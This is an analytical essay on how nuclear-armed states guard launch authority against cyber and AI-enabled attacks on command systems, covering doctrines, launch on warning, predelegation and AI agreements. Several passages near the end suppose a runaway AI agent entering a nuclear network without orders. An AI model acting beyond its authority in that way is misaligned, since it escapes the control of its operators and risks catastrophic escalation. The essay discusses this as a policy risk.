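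Several nuclear-armed states threaten to use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. They usually don't specify the kind of attack, so the threats could cover malicious code. No nuclear-armed state appears to have cited a rival's AI as its reason for changing who may launch nuclear weapons or how early they may be launched.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

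North Korea makes the broadest threat. Under a law of September 2022, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command system, according to the state media text in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". The law also permits nuclear use after a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command organisation, the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

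The word "automatically" could mean a machine, but it could just as well mean officers with standing orders to carry out a plan decided in advance. North Korea does not seem to have published anything about sensors or computers that would start a launch. Either way, the threshold is low, because the North Korean law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, whereas Eisenhower's instructions and reportedly Perimeter required evidence of nuclear explosions. A cyber attack could endanger the system without killing anyone, and a power failure could look like a cyber attack. According to *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, a commentary from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, the law greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

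In March 2026 North Korea also revised its constitution. South Korea released a text in May, and the North posted its own in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Under Article 89, Kim Jong Un commands the nuclear forces and "may" delegate their use to the state nuclear command organisation. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), this was the first time North Korea had mentioned delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) plays down the change, because Kim had most likely arranged for delegation years earlier and was now publicising it.

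Some press reports confused the law with the constitution. The News, for instance, presented the automatic strike as part of the new changes, although it dates from 2022. Article 89 gives Kim an option but does not provide for an automatic launch.

Delegation under Article 89 would do more to help North Korea retaliate after Kim's death than after a cyber attack. If Kim died after delegating, the command organisation could give the order, but it would still need working links to the launchers, which an intruder could cut as easily as Kim's own. The Institute for the Study of War says mobile launchers hiding in remote areas could lose contact with any central body, so it calls the option to delegate necessary but probably insufficient. To solve that problem, Kim would have to give authority to officers much closer to the missiles.

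Kim has strong reasons not to delegate launch authority. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes a balancing act between making his weapons more usable and preserving a highly personal system of rule. Kim would have to trust any officer who could fire without his permission. The balance gets harder to keep as the arsenal grows. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons, with capacity to make roughly 7 to 18 more each year.

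Analysts mostly attribute these arrangements to fear of missiles and assassination. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's launchers and leaders. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, told The News that the American and Israeli killing of Iranian leaders was "the wake-up call". Those killings came after the 2022 law, so they cannot explain it, and they explain little about the constitution if Kim was publicising an older plan. Fear of cyber attack is at most an inferred cause, because the law's wording covers such an attack but North Korea has not named one as its reason.

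### Russia's condition on disrupted retaliation

Russia's nuclear doctrine, the Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is an adversary's action against critical state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The condition covers any means of attack, so bombing a command bunker, jamming a transmitter or planting code in a launch network could all meet it.

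A side-by-side comparison by the Belfer Center shows that the 2020 version already had almost the same condition. AI improved greatly between 2020 and 2024, but President Putin barely changed this condition when he revised other parts in November 2024. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use after a conventional attack that put the state's "very existence" in jeopardy. The new version requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

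The doctrine also lists ten military risks that nuclear deterrence should counter. The list includes missile defence, precision conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite systems and directed-energy weapons, but not cyber attack or AI. Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves, and some could damage electronics, so Russia states a fear of one form of electronic attack. Its fear of cyber attack on nuclear command can only be inferred from the broad wording of the doctrine's condition for nuclear use.

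Even when a condition is met, Russia's president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the doctrine makes it a principle to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. The condition covering attacks on command was already in force in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged the warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Under the 2024 version of the doctrine, however, Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, so it could hold the United States, Britain or France responsible for a similar strike.

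Another condition is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. This allows launch on warning without promising it. The doctrine makes centralised command over nuclear use a principle, and it does not mention Perimeter or predelegation. It also aims to convince adversaries that retaliation is inevitable. If the centre lost its links to its nuclear forces, Russia would struggle to keep command centralised and still ensure retaliation without something like Perimeter.

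### The American threat since 2018

The United States gave the clearest official warning about attacks on NC3. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and warning systems. The review also cited cyber threats as one reason to modernise NC3, and they are plausibly a reason for the nuclear threat too.

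The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the explicit list. It still reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" in defence of vital interests, as the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* recounts, and it kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear strategic attacks. A serious attack on NC3 would probably fall within that range, but a rival would have to infer this.

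The threat of a nuclear response is meant to deter a rival from disabling US command or warning systems as a low-risk first move. But a rival may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over malware that had killed nobody. It might also attack a satellite or radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces without realising that this could bring a nuclear response. The United States could reduce the confusion by naming the systems it cares most about, but that would give an attacker a list of targets.

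Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in conventional wars, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Such options would let a president answer an attack on NC3 with a few nuclear weapons instead of hundreds. The threat to retaliate would be easier to believe, and the president would be more tempted to carry it out.

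### China and launch on warning

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It has not announced a policy of launch on warning, but its 2015 defence white paper listed strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid reaction among the nuclear capabilities China meant to improve, all of which launch on warning requires.

Most of the newer evidence comes from the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's armed forces. The Pentagon calls China's version of launch on warning "early warning counterstrike". It judged that China had "probably made progress" towards this in 2024 and would keep training for it through the decade, in a passage from California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. Three developments support the judgement:

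- China launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, according to The Tribune. The Pentagon thinks the satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and get an alert to commanders in three or four minutes.
- China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly, according to Breaking Defense (2025).
- In December 2024 China tested rapid missile launches.

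The Pentagon has reason to stress the threat, and outsiders can photograph silos but can't see inside them. The satellites and solid-fuel missiles would be useful to China even if it planned to wait for the first explosions before launching. But combined with China's official interest in rapid reaction, they make a move towards launch on warning likely.

China could present a launch on warning as consistent with its no-first-use pledge, because the enemy would have fired first. But if the warning were false, China would have started the nuclear war.

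Missile defence gives China one reason to launch early. Suppose it has 100 missiles in silos and an American strike destroys 90. Under the assumptions of the North Korean example, American interceptors could engage all ten survivors, and fewer than one would get through on average. If China launched all 100 on warning, the interceptors could engage only 11, and the other 89 would face no defence. Golden Dome would strengthen this motive.

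Precision weapons give China a similar reason, because conventional missiles might destroy some of its silos or command posts before it decides how to respond. The size of the American arsenal matters too. The United States has around 3,700 warheads, while China had slightly more than 600 in 2024 and is on course for over 1,000 by 2030, according to Breaking Defense. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so the United States could now deploy more of its stored warheads.

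Fear of cyber attack on command is a poor explanation for China's launch-on-warning posture, although Acton and his colleagues documented that fear. Launch on warning requires satellites, processing centres and communications to work within minutes, and a government worried mainly about intruders in its networks would be reluctant to depend on them so heavily. Firing early helps if the enemy is about to destroy the command links, because the order can go out first, but not if malicious code is already inside them. China's behaviour therefore suggests that it is more worried about missiles. Its motives are still uncertain, and Perry World House writes that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, only the third ever, highlighted that uncertainty.

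### India and Pakistan

In January 2003, India's cabinet security committee announced that only the civilian political leadership could authorise nuclear retaliation. The committee also approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation "in all eventualities", but did not identify who would take over or whether any of them were soldiers. The announcement is evidence that India planned for succession if the leader dies, but not that it predelegated authority to commanders who have only lost contact with the leader.

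In October 2026 India's delegate Manish Tewari told the United Nations that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that people should decide on nuclear use, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He was talking about machines making decisions, not about a rival using AI to break into India's networks.

Pakistan has not promised to avoid using nuclear weapons first. Its officials maintain that a central body, the National Command Authority, controls every weapon, including the short-range Nasr missile, first tested in 2011. Foreign analysts have long suspected that Pakistan would have to delegate authority over Nasr in a war, because Indian troops could overrun a battery near the border or cut it off from headquarters. No public document confirms such a plan. Nasr is usually explained as a response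 to India's stronger conventional army, and fear of cyber attack rarely comes up in the debate.

If Pakistan does intend to delegate, it might have to decide very quickly. In May 2025 a conflict between India and Pakistan escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

### The price of firing early or sharing authority

Suppose a state detects missiles with a 30-minute flight time. Its satellites alert commanders after four minutes, and its radars confirm the attack after ten. Like the United States, it needs about one minute to write a launch order and two more to fire missiles from silos. The timeline compares three ways of preparing to retaliate.

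| Minutes after enemy launch | Launch on warning | Predelegated authority | Submarines that can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leader can begin to decide, using satellite data alone | Leader tries to stay in contact with commanders | No launch decision needed |
| 10 | Radar supports the warning or casts doubt on it | Commanders check whether the leader can still be reached | No launch decision needed |
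| 27 | Last chance to order a launch from the silos | Commanders without contact may have to judge alone | No launch decision needed |
| 30 | Warheads land, or the warning proves false | Explosions give commanders much better evidence | Leader or successor starts to assess the damage |
| Days later | A mistaken launch is long past correcting | A commander might still misread the silence | An order can still arrive |

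The leader in the first column has at most 23 minutes to decide after the first alert, or 17 if he waits for radar. Against submarine-launched missiles that arrive in 15 minutes, he would have to decide within 12 minutes of launch, which is eight minutes after the alert. An intruder who delayed the alert by five minutes would leave him three minutes. To regain the time, the state might drop a check or let software combine the data, but either change would make the state easier to deceive.

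Launch on warning can also lead to a launch when nobody has attacked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false warning convincing enough to reach the leader occurs once a decade on average, and that he would act on one in 100 of them. The chance of an accidental launch over 50 years would be about 5 per cent. If intrusions made such warnings twice as common, it would be nearly 10 per cent. This danger grows with every year the posture lasts, but the posture is of benefit only if somebody really attacks.

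Predelegation need not depend on warning sensors, since commanders can be ordered to wait for explosions before firing. The risk of a mistaken launch grows with the number of people who have authority. Suppose each commander has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack with working weapons, and a 0.5 per cent chance of firing by mistake if communication links fail in a crisis.

| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Chance of a mistaken launch in a crisis |
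|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 4.9% |

Giving the first few commanders authority to fire adds most of the security. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of retaliating would have to accept much more risk for each further gain. In the wargame, some teams proposed giving authority to lower-level commanders or to every nuclear site, which would put a real country at the high-risk end of the table. The number of commanders matters less if they may fire only after they confirm nuclear explosions.

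### Safer ways to survive a broken link

Adding communication channels is often the fastest of the safer remedies. A buried cable or a simple radio can be cheap compared with a submarine, and extra channels help every kind of weapon. The channels need different equipment, including separate computers to generate their codes, so that a single cause can't disable them all. Each channel also gives an enemy another way to send a forged order, so crews must authenticate messages on the backup as strictly as on the main link.

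Separating nuclear from conventional networks reduces the risk of inadvertent escalation, but it helps less against an enemy that deliberately targets nuclear forces. Separating them also takes years, even for the United States.

Submarines with standing orders are the best protection against a long silence, because their captains can wait, while a silo crew with missiles on the way cannot. If accidental outages last two hours on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, about 5 per cent last longer than six hours, but only one in 160,000 lasts longer than a day. Very long outages are probably more common in practice, because some faults are much harder to repair than others. Still, a rule requiring the captain to wait a day and also find other evidence that his country has been destroyed would screen out nearly all accidents.

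Standing orders at sea have drawbacks too. The crew must be physically able to fire without a code from ashore, which removes one protection against an unauthorised launch. The government also cannot change the orders once it loses contact, even if the war has ended.

North Korea and Pakistan have no proven fleet of missile submarines that could hide for weeks. They could give sealed orders to mobile launcher crews on land instead, but an enemy would find those crews sooner than submarines, and leaders would have to trust more crews. China has both submarines and mobile missiles, so it could reduce its need for launch on warning by relying less on silos, but its recent construction has increased its reliance on them.

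De-alerting, which India promotes at the United Nations, means keeping nuclear weapons in a condition where they need hours or days of preparation before launch. This makes a hasty launch nearly impossible. But a de-alerted force needs extra orders before it can fire, such as an order to mount warheads on missiles, and an attacker might block any of them. De-alerting is therefore safest for a country whose weapons are well hidden and whose crews can receive orders in several ways.

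An AI leader can influence which remedy its rival picks. If the leader appears able to find submarines as well as break into networks, relying on submarines to retaliate later looks less safe, and the rival has more reason to fire early. The leader might prevent this by leaving the rival's submarines alone, but it would have to convince the rival that it was doing so.

### Promises about AI and nuclear command

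In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not forbid interference, but it gives a government whose warning systems fail a reason to call its rival before assuming it is under attack. China is not a party to the agreement.

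In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). They did not define human control, so a country could let AI assess the warning data, recommend a response and draft the order, and still claim that a person had made the decision. The statement is also about each country's own launch decision, so it does not cover attempts to hack the other's NC3.

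The UN General Assembly went further in 2025. It demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the resolution does not show that a state wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one carries little weight with most of the countries it concerns.

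In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments planned the next round for November, but neither seems to have published a result. War on the Rocks notes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification, and treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other.

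A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could help if an AI agent entered a nuclear network without being ordered to. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said both leaders should quickly learn of an incident involving nuclear command. The channel's weakness is that a government caught in a deliberate intrusion would also want to call it an accident.

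Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's NC3, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wants to ban AI from attacking nuclear command or deciding to use nuclear weapons on its own, and wants both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

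These rules would reduce the danger of a runaway agent, which the incidents of 2026 have made easier to imagine. But as reported, they restrict an AI's freedom to act on its own more than they restrict attacks. A president who personally ordered an AI-assisted intrusion into a rival's launch network would comply with both rules. Acton's proposed norm against cyber interference with nuclear command and Futter's moratorium on hacking nuclear forces would forbid it. A state behind in AI would want these promises most, but an AI leader would have to give up the most to make them.

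The wider politics are unfavourable to agreement. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without one, a few months after New START expired. Perry World House nevertheless thinks states may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear or AI issues, because concern about AI has already produced modest progress. The 2024 statement supports this view, though both sides gave up very little to make it.

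### Why nobody can prove they have no access

Even governments that wanted to ban cyber attacks on NC3 would struggle to check each other's compliance. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles until the visits stopped in 2020. But an exploit is information, which an intelligence agency can copy in seconds and store anywhere, so an inspector who found none in one building would learn almost nothing about whether the agency kept any elsewhere.

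Inspectors could instead look for intruders in the target's network, but the target would not let its rival examine the system that launches its weapons. It would have to search alone, and it might find nothing only because the intruder was well hidden. Suppose the target, which trails in AI, thinks there is an even chance that its rival has access. If its search would find an intruder 60 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers its estimate to about 29 per cent. If the rival's better AI reduces the chance of detection to 20 per cent, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 44 per cent, so the rival's lead in AI makes its honest assurances harder to believe.

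The leader could try to prove its good faith by revealing an intrusion and withdrawing. The laggard would then repair that flaw and wonder how many others the leader had kept secret. Revealing the intrusion might also expose methods the leader was using elsewhere, perhaps against terrorists or a third country, so its intelligence agencies would object. A network free of intrusions today may also be penetrated later, especially if AI can quickly find new flaws.

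Access gained for spying can often be used for sabotage, so a ban on attacks on command systems would leave much of the danger in place if it allowed spying. But forbidding spying too would deprive each side of information that might calm it in a crisis.

A pledge could still have some effect without full verification. If a victim found an intrusion and identified the state responsible, that state might lose allies or face sanctions for breaking a public promise. Officials who had to justify breaking the promise might also send more of these operations to the president for approval. The pledge would deter careless or marginal intrusions more than one that a government thought might decide a nuclear war.
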